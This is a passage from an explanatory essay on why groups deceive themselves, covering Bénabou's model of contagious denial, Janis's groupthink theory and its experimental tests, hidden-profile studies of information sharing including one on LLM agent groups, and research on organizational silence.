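The left side is the gap between the good and bad prospects, multiplied by the chance of bad news. The right side is what a member loses when everyone else carries on despite bad news. If the news is good nine times in ten, and θ is 2 after good news and −2 after bad, the left side is 0.4. If half of each member's fortunes depend on the others, the right side is 1, and people whose dread is neither very weak nor very strong can settle into either realism or denial. If only a tenth depends on them, the right side is 0.2 and there is only one stable outcome. Collective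 denial is therefore most likely where people have tied their savings, skills or reputations to a group and can't easily leave.

Denial can also spread more easily as the stakes rise. If each partner's denial had caused the other a loss of only 1.5, the resulting dread would have been 0.75, and nobody would have accepted a loss of 1 to avoid it. When the loss is 4, denial spreads. In the full model, a worse prospect also increases the loss from one's own mistakes, which can shock members out of denial when they depend less on one another.

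In Bénabou's model, some people who would never deceive themselves if they worked alone always do so in a group. A summativist can accept this, because every belief in the model is some member's belief. But we could not predict the group's denial by adding up the biases its members would have alone, since they might have none. The denial comes from the way the members' fortunes depend on one another, and a different set of equally anxious people in the same position would also deceive themselves.

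### From the top down

People in an organization rarely have equal power to hurt each other. Suppose Emil manages the restaurant and Dora works for him. His denial could make her lose her job, a loss of 4, while hers would make him lose only 1. Her denial would cause him half a unit of dread, which is less than the downside of denial, so it can't change his mind, but his can change hers. If he has his own reasons for ignoring the letter, she will ignore it too, and if he faces it, so will she.

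Bénabou proves a more general version. When the difference in power between a manager and the workers is large enough, the workers face bad news if the manager always faces it and deny it if the manager always denies it. The workers influence the manager only when both sides are already partly in denial. Bénabou thinks this helps explain why a dictator need not censor constantly, since people who have to live under a regime will persuade one another that it is not so bad.

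Bénabou's subordinates are sincere, unlike Galeotti's advisers, who fear losing the leader's favor, and the despotic boss's staff, who only pretend to agree. Sincere belief should show in what people do in private. Bénabou notes that employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have sold at almost any point before the company collapsed, and most never did. This is good evidence that they believed in the company, but weaker evidence that they deceived themselves, because an employee who had seen only what the executives chose to publish was simply misled.

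The model also explains why a group might refuse to hear a warning that it would gladly have arranged in advance. Once Dora and Emil have paid for the equipment, an accountant who reminds them of the rent can only bring back their dread, so they will avoid him. Because they know they will avoid him, denial is safer from the start. But suppose they had hired an auditor whom they could not dismiss, and who was more likely than not to raise the subject again. Denial would then save each of them less than 1 of dread on average, and they wouldn't give up 1 for it. Bénabou sees protection for whistleblowers and free speech as commitments of this kind. Such commitments also help when the news is good, because people who know they would have buried bad news can't fully trust good news.

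### Choosing not to look

People also avoid finding out the news, instead of denying it once they have it. Many refuse tests for HIV or for inherited cancer risks, even when nobody else would learn the result. A second version of Bénabou's model covers such cases. In it, people forget nothing and only choose whether to look, and they dislike learning early about a future that might be very good or very bad.

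Another invented example shows why denial can spread. Suppose a man's distress today is the square of the loss he currently expects, and there is an even chance that his company is in trouble. If it is and he doesn't know, he will make a mistake that makes him lose 1. When his colleagues are well informed, he looks, because knowing the truth lets him avoid the mistake and expect no loss, whereas not knowing leaves him with an expected loss of 0.5 and distress of 0.25. Now suppose his colleagues haven't looked, and their mistakes will add 4 to his loss if the company is in trouble. If he looks, his distress is equally likely to be 0 or 16, an average of 8. If he doesn't look, he has an even chance of losing 5, so his expected loss is 2.5 and his distress is 6.25. He therefore doesn't look, although his ignorance makes his expected loss larger.

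Here the avoidance of risk spreads, so ignorance can become contagious even when a man would gain a large enough windfall from his colleagues' mistakes. If he doesn't look at the figures, he is willfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, but his company may still be self-deceived if the figures are in its own files.

### Assumptions and tests

Bénabou deliberately left several familiar causes of group error out of his model to show that denial can spread without them. The group's members have no private information to conceal from each other, and they gain nothing from agreeing. Real organizations contain friendship, fear, lies and departments that don't share information, so the model can't be used to determine how much of any actual disaster was caused by the one mechanism it isolates.

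Bénabou's model makes predictions that rival explanations don't. Economists often explain investment manias as herding, in which people with limited private information sensibly take others' purchases as a sign that an investment is good. Publishing the missing information should then weaken the herd. In Bénabou's model it shouldn't help, because everyone already has the information. Another explanation is that people only pretend to agree because they fear the boss, in which case the boss should welcome a confidential warning. But Bénabou cites leaders who ignored such warnings to their own ruin, including a memo from an Enron vice president to the company's chief executive.

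The experiments he cites support the assumption that individuals handle bad news poorly. Eil and Rao gave people repeated, accurate information about how they ranked on intelligence or physical attractiveness, and paid them to estimate their rank accurately. Participants adjusted their estimates almost correctly after good news but too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when ranks were assigned at random and so did not reflect their intelligence or looks. Outside the laboratory, Choi and Lou found that investment fund managers traded more boldly after a successful year but no more cautiously after a poor one.

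None of this tests whether denial spreads. In 2013, Bénabou wrote that there was still no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market, and he relied instead on case studies, official inquiries and evidence such as the houses that mortgage traders bought for themselves near the peak of the boom. A direct test would give pairs of people the same bad news and vary only whether one partner's overconfidence costs the other money or earns it. If Bénabou's account is right, people should copy a partner's denial when it costs them money and resist it when it earns them some. People who simply like to agree would copy it in both cases.

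## Does the wish for agreement make groups ignore warnings?

Irving Janis's older theory of groupthink centers on the wish to agree with one's colleagues, which Bénabou left out of his model. Janis set out the theory in a magazine article, *Groupthink* (1971), and then in a 1972 book, which he revised ten years later. He had read hundreds of documents about American foreign policy disasters, and he doubted that stupidity explained them, because the advisers involved were some of the most capable people in government. He thought they had kept up their confidence in themselves and one another instead of examining the plan.

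### The chain of causes

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, describe Janis's theory as a causal chain before criticizing it. The chain starts with cohesion, roughly how much the members like one another and want to belong to the group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Some of the other conditions concern the group itself: it hears few outside opinions, its leader pushes his own preference, it has no methodical way of comparing options, and its members have similar backgrounds and opinions. Others concern the group's situation. The members may be under great stress and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or recent failures may have shaken their confidence.

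In these conditions, members seek agreement because it calms them and protects their self-esteem. This produces eight symptoms, which Janis illustrated mainly with the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, a brigade of Cuban exiles landed there under a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within days. President Kennedy's advisers had wrongly assumed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that his army couldn't dislodge the exiles. The advisers remained confident about secrecy even after news of the plan began to leak, which Janis saw as an illusion of invulnerability. He saw their low opinion of Castro as a stereotype of the enemy.

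The group also had warnings. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, sent the president a memorandum with strong objections. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to explain his misgivings to the group, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Janis took this as a sign that the group did not question its own morality. When someone voiced a doubt, Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut it at once, which put pressure on dissenters. Two men acted as "mindguards", Janis's term for members who shield a group from unwelcome information. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group, and the president's brother Robert told Schlesinger not to press his objections any further.

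Schlesinger censored himself in the meetings, asking only a few timid questions, and later blamed himself for it. Such silence supported an illusion of unanimity. He remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had very different assumptions about the plan. The eighth symptom is collective rationalization, in which members invent reasons to discount warnings. Janis gave the example of Pearl Harbor in 1941, where American naval commanders convinced themselves that Japan would never dare to attack because it would surely lose the resulting war.

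The symptoms lead to defects in how the group decides. It considers too few options and goals, gathers too little information and pays most attention to whatever supports its plan. It doesn't reconsider the risks of the option it prefers or the merits of those it rejected, and it makes no backup plans. These defects make a bad decision likely, though not certain. Janis later insisted that groupthink could be diagnosed only if practically all the symptoms were present, along with the conditions that precede them and the defects that follow.

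### What Kennedy changed

In October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He consulted nearly the same people as before, but ran the discussions differently. He invited outside experts and let the members question them closely, encouraged members to talk to trusted colleagues in their own departments, and split the group into smaller ones. He stayed away from some meetings so that his opinion wouldn't influence the others. The group chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles.

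Janis thought these procedures made the difference, since the people were much the same. But they had also been through a humiliating failure eighteen months earlier, which might have made them more careful under any procedure. The psychologist Clark McCauley, who reanalyzed Janis's cases in 1989, pointed out that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, and took care only over which response to choose. He classified the first decision as groupthink.

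### Testing the theory on history

These cases can't test the theory by themselves, because Janis built it from them. In 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried a partial test by coding leaders' public statements about five decisions. Janis had attributed three of them to groupthink: the Bay of Pigs, the advance into North Korea and the escalation in Vietnam. The other two were the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe's economies. According to Esser's 1998 review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, as Janis would predict, but did not disparage their opponents more. Public statements are weak evidence of private deliberation, though, because a president who has decided to invade has reason to make the issue sound simple however carefully he considered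 it.

In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues compared ten cases more thoroughly. They used books and articles about each case to build a profile of how the group worked, then checked how closely it matched ideal profiles of groupthink, other kinds of poor decision-making and careful deliberation. Esser reports that the results agreed with Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Of three others that Janis had only suggested, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany matched groupthink, but two American rescue missions did not. The researchers also estimated how strongly each factor predicted the next. Faults in a group's organization and procedures strongly predicted agreement-seeking, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted defects in decision-making. Cohesion and stressful situations predicted little.

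This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the books were written after the outcome of each decision was known. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn that a group failed infer that it worked badly. Janis co-wrote a 1987 study of 19 international crises, which found that presidents whose decision-making had more defects got worse results for American interests. The same doubt applies to this study, because anyone judging how those decisions were made would probably have known the results.

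McCauley compared six groupthink decisions with two others and concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes his own preference, and members who resemble one another. Aldag and Fuller's tally of his results suggests the pattern is weak. Six of the conditions he considered varied between cases. They were present 21 times out of a possible 36 (58 percent) in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 (42 percent) in the others. Without the Watergate cover-up, which had all six, the groupthink figure falls to 50 percent. Cohesion was high in all eight cases, so they couldn't show whether groupthink happens without it.

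Roderick Kramer, who studies organizations, raised a different problem in 1998. He reexamined the Bay of Pigs using records that the government had released since Janis wrote. He argued that President Kennedy had sought more outside advice than Janis thought, and had relied more on his own reading of the situation than on any consensus among his advisers. If so, the advisers' agreement may have resulted from his decision rather than caused it. Some of Janis's own evidence fits this interpretation. When Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, he said the president had made up his mind.

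### Testing it in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effects of leadership and cohesion, which tend to be hard to tell apart in historical cases. In 1977, Matie Flowers asked four-person teams of students to solve the problems of a troubled school, with some facts known to only one member. She trained some team leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, students decided which employees a company should lay off, and groups with directive leaders also discussed fewer solutions. Contrary to Janis's theory, the strangers in her experiment held back more information than students who had worked together for fifteen weeks.

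Of the five laboratory studies of leadership in Esser's review, four supported Janis and one had mixed results. Aldag and Fuller object that the finding is nearly true by definition, because a leader who promotes his own view and cuts off discussion will leave alternatives unexamined. The objection is fair for the number of solutions a group considers, but it applies less to the facts that members contribute, since a leader could push a solution and still hear everything relevant to it.

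The evidence for cohesion as a cause is much weaker. In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though their data suggested that cohesion might do harm in large groups held together by personal liking. In several experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. Janis had expected people who feel accepted to be less afraid to speak but also less inclined to think critically. The experiments support the first prediction better.

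Only one of the experiments that Esser reviewed tested insulation. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but contrary to his theory they felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. The claim that insulation matters therefore rests mostly on the historical cases, which are prone to hindsight bias.

Few researchers have tested Janis's groupthink theory as a whole. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, cites a broader experiment by Won-Woo Park in 2000, which tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two received support, and seven had statistically significant results in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was partially correct, which Aldag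 finds remarkable. Aldag complains that people now use "groupthink" for whatever came before a bad decision, so no failure could count against the theory.

### A threatened reputation

Janis's defenders have two replies. The first, from Esser, is that groupthink is like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognize without finding every symptom. A group with no enemy, for example, has nobody to stereotype. This reply is reasonable, but Janis rejected it, and it makes the theory harder to refute. The second is that the experiments never created groupthink. Telling strangers that they have compatible personalities doesn't make them a close-knit group, and students who solve an imaginary company's problems have little to fear from getting them wrong.

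Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tried to fix both faults. They saw groupthink as an effort to protect a shared, positive image of the group when something threatens it. They put 180 students into groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave half the groups tags with a group name and had them list what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. To create a threat, they told half the groups that they would be filmed and that recordings of groups that did badly would be used in training classes.

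Each group then had to advise a factory where an aging worker, Joe, was holding up an assembly line. The obvious answer, moving Joe off the line, scored 3 out of 7. Rotating the workers every hour, so that the work never piled up, scored 7. These were the average scores:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

In this experiment, cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would predict, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. The difference between cohesive groups with and without a threat was not statistically significant, and the cohesive, threatened groups did not report the most symptoms of groupthink. Cohesive groups did see their solutions as less risky than other groups saw theirs.

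A later experiment with 123 students tested the explanation more directly. All the groups were cohesive, and some of those under threat worked while music played. The researchers told these groups that the music would probably distract them and harm their performance, though a pretest had shown that it made no difference. The groups could therefore blame the music if they failed, so they had less need to protect their image. Turner and colleagues found that threatened groups with this excuse made significantly better decisions than threatened groups without it.

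This is the best experimental evidence here that a motive, not just a lack of information, can worsen a group's decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false. The researchers suspected that threatened groups handicap themselves, as a student might avoid studying so that he can blame a poor grade on lack of effort rather than ability. Alternatively, the excuse may simply have reduced people's anxiety, which can impair thinking even when no one wishes to protect the group.

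### Appointed critics

One of Janis's remedies was to have at least one member play devil's advocate by arguing against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001. People who heard a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard a devil's advocate. One likely reason is that listeners don't need to consider why a devil's advocate holds his view, because they know he is playing a role.

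An appointed critic might even make a group more complacent. Turner and colleagues recall Janis's observation that Lyndon Johnson's advisers on Vietnam let a doubter raise objections as long as these didn't shake the group's confidence. The members could then tell themselves that they tolerated dissent. This also complicates measuring groupthink with questionnaires, because members of such a group would sincerely report that it welcomed criticism.

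Making people answer for their decisions may work better. In a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups played prison administrators after a riot. Those that expected to be held accountable found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A follow-up study found similar effects among men but not women.

### Belief or mere agreement

Groupthink as Janis defined it could be self-deception. He distinguished the "non-deliberate suppression of critical thought" from silence out of fear of punishment. In groupthink, he wrote, a wish to avoid disunity inclines each member to believe that the plan is sound. If the members also have good evidence against the plan, they have deceived themselves.

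But people can also agree in public while privately keeping their doubts, which is only conformity. McCauley found this in two of the six groupthink decisions he examined, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, and thought that members of the other four groups had accepted the majority's view. So the Bay of Pigs, Janis's main example, doesn't clearly fit his own definition of groupthink. Directive leadership is the cause of groupthink with the most consistent support, but in Leana's experiment, groups with a directive leader tended to adopt the leader's solution while their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

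Schlesinger knew his objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion and kept quiet about them in the meetings, so he was not self-deceived. Advisers who never heard the three objections that Rusk withheld were uninformed on those points. Kennedy had Schlesinger's memorandum and had listened to Fulbright. If he discounted their warnings because he wanted the invasion to work, he deceived himself, but if he took them seriously and decided to risk it anyway, he was gambling. His advisers' agreement might have made either easier, so we can't tell from it which he did.

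## Why do groups overlook facts that only some members know?

Secretary of State Rusk deliberately kept three officials' objections from Kennedy's advisers, but groups also overlook facts when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Pia, the trustees of a charity, must choose between two buildings for a new clinic. All three know the same four merits of building B. Building A has six merits, but each trustee knows only two, with no overlap.

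| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia knows | 2 | 4 |
| Omar knows | 2 (different) | 4 (the same) |
| Pia knows | 2 (different again) | 4 (the same) |
| Together they know | 6 | 4 |

If every merit counts equally, each trustee sensibly prefers B, and a quick vote would be unanimous. But if they all shared everything they knew, they would count six merits for A and four for B. Psychologists call a task like this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when members combine the facts they hold separately.

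### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then, in groups of four, choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. All three descriptions also included neutral details.

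In some groups every member read the full descriptions, while in others each member read only part of them, though the four members together had all the information. One version of the partial descriptions favored B by showing each member all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones, but just two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones. In another version, two members' descriptions favored B and two favored C, because the researchers expected disagreement to bring out more facts.

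| | Students preferring A beforehand | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions favoring B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions split between B and C | 21% | 12% |

The researchers had warned the students that other members might have information they lacked. Even so, in the groups whose descriptions favored B, private support for him rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after. When the students listed what they remembered, those with partial descriptions recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read these points. They did not recall significantly more of his bad points, which the discussion could have taught them.

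Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, published by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch in 2009, combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups. Discussion favored facts that everyone already knew, averaging 0.69 on a scale where 0 means equal time for both kinds of fact and 1 is the maximum bias. Teams that discussed more of their members' unique facts performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. But teams shared more information when their members were similar or could have found the answer alone, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing information shared the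 least.

### Who might mention a fact

Part of the explanation is chance, because the more people know a fact, the more people might think to mention it. Suppose each trustee has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any particular merit she knows, independently of the others. Only one trustee knows each merit of A, so it has a 30 percent chance of coming up. All three know each merit of B, so the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and the chance that it comes up is about 66 percent.

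Nadia began with two merits of A and could learn four more from the others. On average, she hears 1.2 of them and leaves the meeting knowing 3.2 merits of A and four of B. To change her mind, she would have to hear at least three of the four, which has about an 8 percent chance of happening. No one in this example favors B for a bad reason or deliberately holds anything back.

If chance matters in this way, common facts should have a bigger advantage over unique ones in larger groups. When each of eight members has the same 30 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everyone knows has a 94 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has a 30 percent chance. Larger groups do tend to talk longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on what everyone knows.

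Professional training doesn't remove the pattern. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, asked teams of three physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. Some details went to all three doctors, and the rest were divided among them. The doctors were more likely to discuss the shared details and raised them earlier. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar bias in groups deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. These results fit the chance explanation, but people who simply prefer to discuss shared information would produce them too.

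### What earns a speaker credit

There is some evidence for such a preference. *Mutual Enhancement*, by Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, reports three experiments in which people judged one another more favorably when they mentioned facts that both already knew. In one experiment, this did not depend on how much people liked their partners or how similar they thought their opinions were.

Groups may overlook these facts because a listener can check a familiar fact but has to take a new one on trust. *A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement* describes two experiments with pairs of people. Partners rated each other as more capable after discussing facts they both already knew, but only when accuracy mattered more to them. In the second experiment, an outsider sent some pairs a message that validated what they had discussed. Pairs who had discussed unshared facts and received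 no validation gave each other the lowest ratings for ability.

A member who offers a new fact may look less competent for it, which could discourage her from speaking up even if she has no reason to fear punishment. People who already seem competent have less to lose. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, experts, leaders and members with high status discuss more unshared information than others.

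In *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014) suggest a different reason for the credit: people think better of someone who confirms their preferences. A hidden profile makes these explanations hard to separate, because when Omar praises the parking at building B, he is telling Nadia something she already knows and likes to hear.

### Judging new facts by old preferences

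Many members would not change their minds even if every fact came out. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this without a group in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. In one experiment, people received one member's information about a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion in which all the members' facts had come out. Nobody could interrupt them, withhold a fact or press them to agree, yet across two experiments people hardly ever found the best option. They judged each new fact by whether it fit the preference they had already formed.

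Repetition may strengthen that preference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people fail to correct for how often they hear something. If all three trustees mention the parking, it may feel like three merits instead of one.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found the bias in people reading alone, which seems to support the summative account. But the bias works against A only because each person starts with a misleading selection of facts, which depends on how the group divided its information. If Nadia had first learned all ten merits, the same tendency to defend her first impression would have helped A.

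### Counting preferences instead of pooling facts

Some groups may hardly use their facts. Members may instead say which option they prefer and settle on the one with the most support. Stasser and Titus's results are consistent with this. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had started with at least as much support as any rival. Only seven groups with partial descriptions chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred him. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the students' private opinions also moved toward the winner, and those opinions need not have changed if the students were only giving way to a majority.

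In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of strangers with groups in which some or all members knew one another. Each group had to identify the guilty suspect in a case. Strangers did best when everyone had all the evidence, but groups with acquaintances did best when each member held different clues. The researchers found that strangers tended to combine their separate opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. This is evidence that how a group reaches a decision matters, although the researchers did not assign the methods. Like Leana's layoffs experiment, the study also counts against Janis's view that closeness is dangerous.

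### What helps

Groups search harder when they believe the problem has a correct answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups of students discussed a murder mystery in which members had different clues. Of the groups who believed they had enough evidence to solve it, 67 percent identified the murderer, compared with 35 percent of those who believed they could only make a judgment. Many decisions in business and politics look more like judgments than puzzles, so the groups making them may stop searching too early.

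The evidence on whether disagreement helps is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected conflicting preferences to help groups, but found that they did not. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others, however, groups whose members initially disagreed solved a hidden profile more often than groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option. This was true even when nobody initially preferred the best option, and groups did better still when somebody did. Appointing a devil's advocate may also improve the decision, though *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that it caused more personal conflict.

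Because high-status members mention more of what only they know, giving each person a recognized area of expertise should help. A trustee whom the others regard as the authority on transport can mention an unfamiliar bus route without having to prove herself. Groups also share more information when their discussion is structured. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between the two, counting instructions to share information or to go through all of it before deciding as structure.

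Longer meetings probably help only if groups get some instruction about how to use the extra time. The physicians brought up common facts first, so a short meeting might end before anyone reached the others. But larger groups already talk for longer without reliably bringing out a greater proportion of unique facts. Preparing beforehand isn't a sure remedy either. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, recommends asking people to recall relevant facts before the meeting. Stasser and Titus's students wrote down everything they could remember before they talked, yet most groups with partial descriptions still chose the wrong candidate.

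Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden profiles to groups of AI agents, programs built on the language models behind chatbots. They tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion, and groups of seven gained almost nothing. Telling one agent in four to dissent doubled the accuracy of groups using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but cut that of groups using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about two thirds. When every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. These agents could use the facts once they had them, unlike Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's human readers. A simple procedure, in which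 agents exchanged a few facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option before deciding, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on those tasks to 80 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but *Consilience* (2026) describes existing methods for groups of agents as only partial solutions.

### When members want one option to win

Stasser and Titus's students had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong candidate. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers even paid members so that all had the same interest in a good choice, and groups still chose an inferior option most of the time. Groups can therefore fail in this way without a motive, and the failure by itself is not self-deception. Each trustee who prefers B believes what her own evidence supports, but the board has missed something that its members jointly know.

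Now suppose that all three trustees own land near building B, and that the land will become more valuable if the clinic opens there. If they didn't own the land, each would have a 60 percent chance of mentioning any merit she knew, and a trustee would leave the meeting knowing an average of 4.4 of A's merits, slightly more than B's four. Owning the land makes each trustee a little less inclined to bring up A's merits, so the chance that she mentions one falls to 30 percent. Each then leaves knowing an average of 3.2 of A's merits, and the board chooses B.

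None of the trustees has to lie, or even notice her own reluctance. What each has heard still favors B, so none of them believes in it against her own evidence. But together they had the evidence against B, and their shared interest kept them from combining it. If a group can have evidence that is divided among its members, the board is deceiving itself about the buildings, even though no individual trustee is.

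If the trustees would have mentioned only 30 percent of the merits anyway, they would have chosen B even without the land, so their interest doesn't explain the choice. Opposing interests might even help. If Nadia owned land near A instead, she would have a reason to mention both of the merits she knew and to ask the others for more.

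## Why does bad news fail to reach the people in charge?

The charity's trustees sat around one table, so any fact one of them mentioned reached them all. In a large organization, a fact may have to go through several layers of managers before it reaches anyone who can act on it, and people are slower to repeat bad news than good.

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Participants in their experiment learned that a stranger should call home about some good or bad news, and were more likely to tell him which kind it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other explanations, such as the recipient's past behavior toward the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

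People may hold back bad news even from someone they will never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports experiments in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if by accident. When the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, except in Madrid. Part of the reason may be that people don't want to upset the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people were just as reluctant to share bad news by text message or email as face to face. The results fit this explanation better than a worry about making a bad impression.

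At work, the person receiving bad news may also control the messenger's pay and promotion. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several older studies in which subordinates played down bad news when reporting to their superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but people seem most likely to do this when they want a promotion or don't trust their supervisor.

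### Organizational silence

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of organizational silence, the widespread withholding of concerns by employees. They argued that many managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and therefore avoid it or question the motives of anyone who offers it. Managers may also believe that employees care only about themselves, that managers know best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way see little reason to ask for opinions. They make decisions centrally, set up no regular way for employees to report problems, and react badly to objections. Employees discuss these reactions with one another and come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers then hear few objections and can easily mistake the silence for agreement.

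In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers. Only 29 percent of the first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

To find out why people keep quiet, Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 people who worked full time while studying for a business degree. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their superiors. Most often it was about the competence of a colleague or boss, or about how the organization worked. Many gave more than one reason for their silence:

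| What they were worried about | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Getting a reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Wasting their effort, because nothing would change | 25% |
| Losing a job, a promotion or some other benefit | 22.5% |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

The 85 percent figure is less striking than it seems, because one occasion was enough to count and the interviewees had volunteered for a study about speaking up. The reasons for silence are more informative because they call for different remedies. An employee who fears punishment might write an anonymous letter, but one who thinks nothing will change won't bother, even if he feels safe. A third may keep quiet out of loyalty, like the man who did not want to make his soon-to-retire predecessor look bad. Neither protection from punishment nor a more responsive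 boss would remove that reason.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Unlike doubters in a case of pluralistic ignorance, these employees knew that others agreed with them and still said nothing to their superiors. The people with the power to fix the problem may therefore have been the only ones who did not know about it.

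### Unspoken rules

Many of the interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others, but people can also bring the habit from elsewhere. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, of beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. A blog summary of the paper, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs. People assume that a boss identifies with whatever they want to criticize and will take a complaint about a procedure personally. They also think that they need solid data or a solution before they mention a problem, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass him, and that speaking up will hurt their careers.

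Adding these beliefs to other known causes helped explain silence better than those causes did alone. People who stay silent for these reasons may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". So a new manager who has never punished anyone may still hear very little. The rule about solid data is especially harmful to early warnings, because the first sign of a problem is usually a suspicion that nobody has had time to check.

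### Five managers

If a warning has to go through five managers and each passes it on four times in five, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If each passes it on nine times in ten, the chance is still only 59 percent. For nine warnings in ten to reach the top, each manager would have to pass on about 98 percent of the warnings they receive.

More warnings would help if they took separate routes. If ten employees reported the same problem through ten different chains of five managers, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one report got through. But people who notice the same problem often work in the same department and report to the same managers. If each manager decides just once whether the problem is worth raising, ten warnings have the same 33 percent chance of getting through as one. The rule against going over the boss's head keeps employees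 from trying another route.

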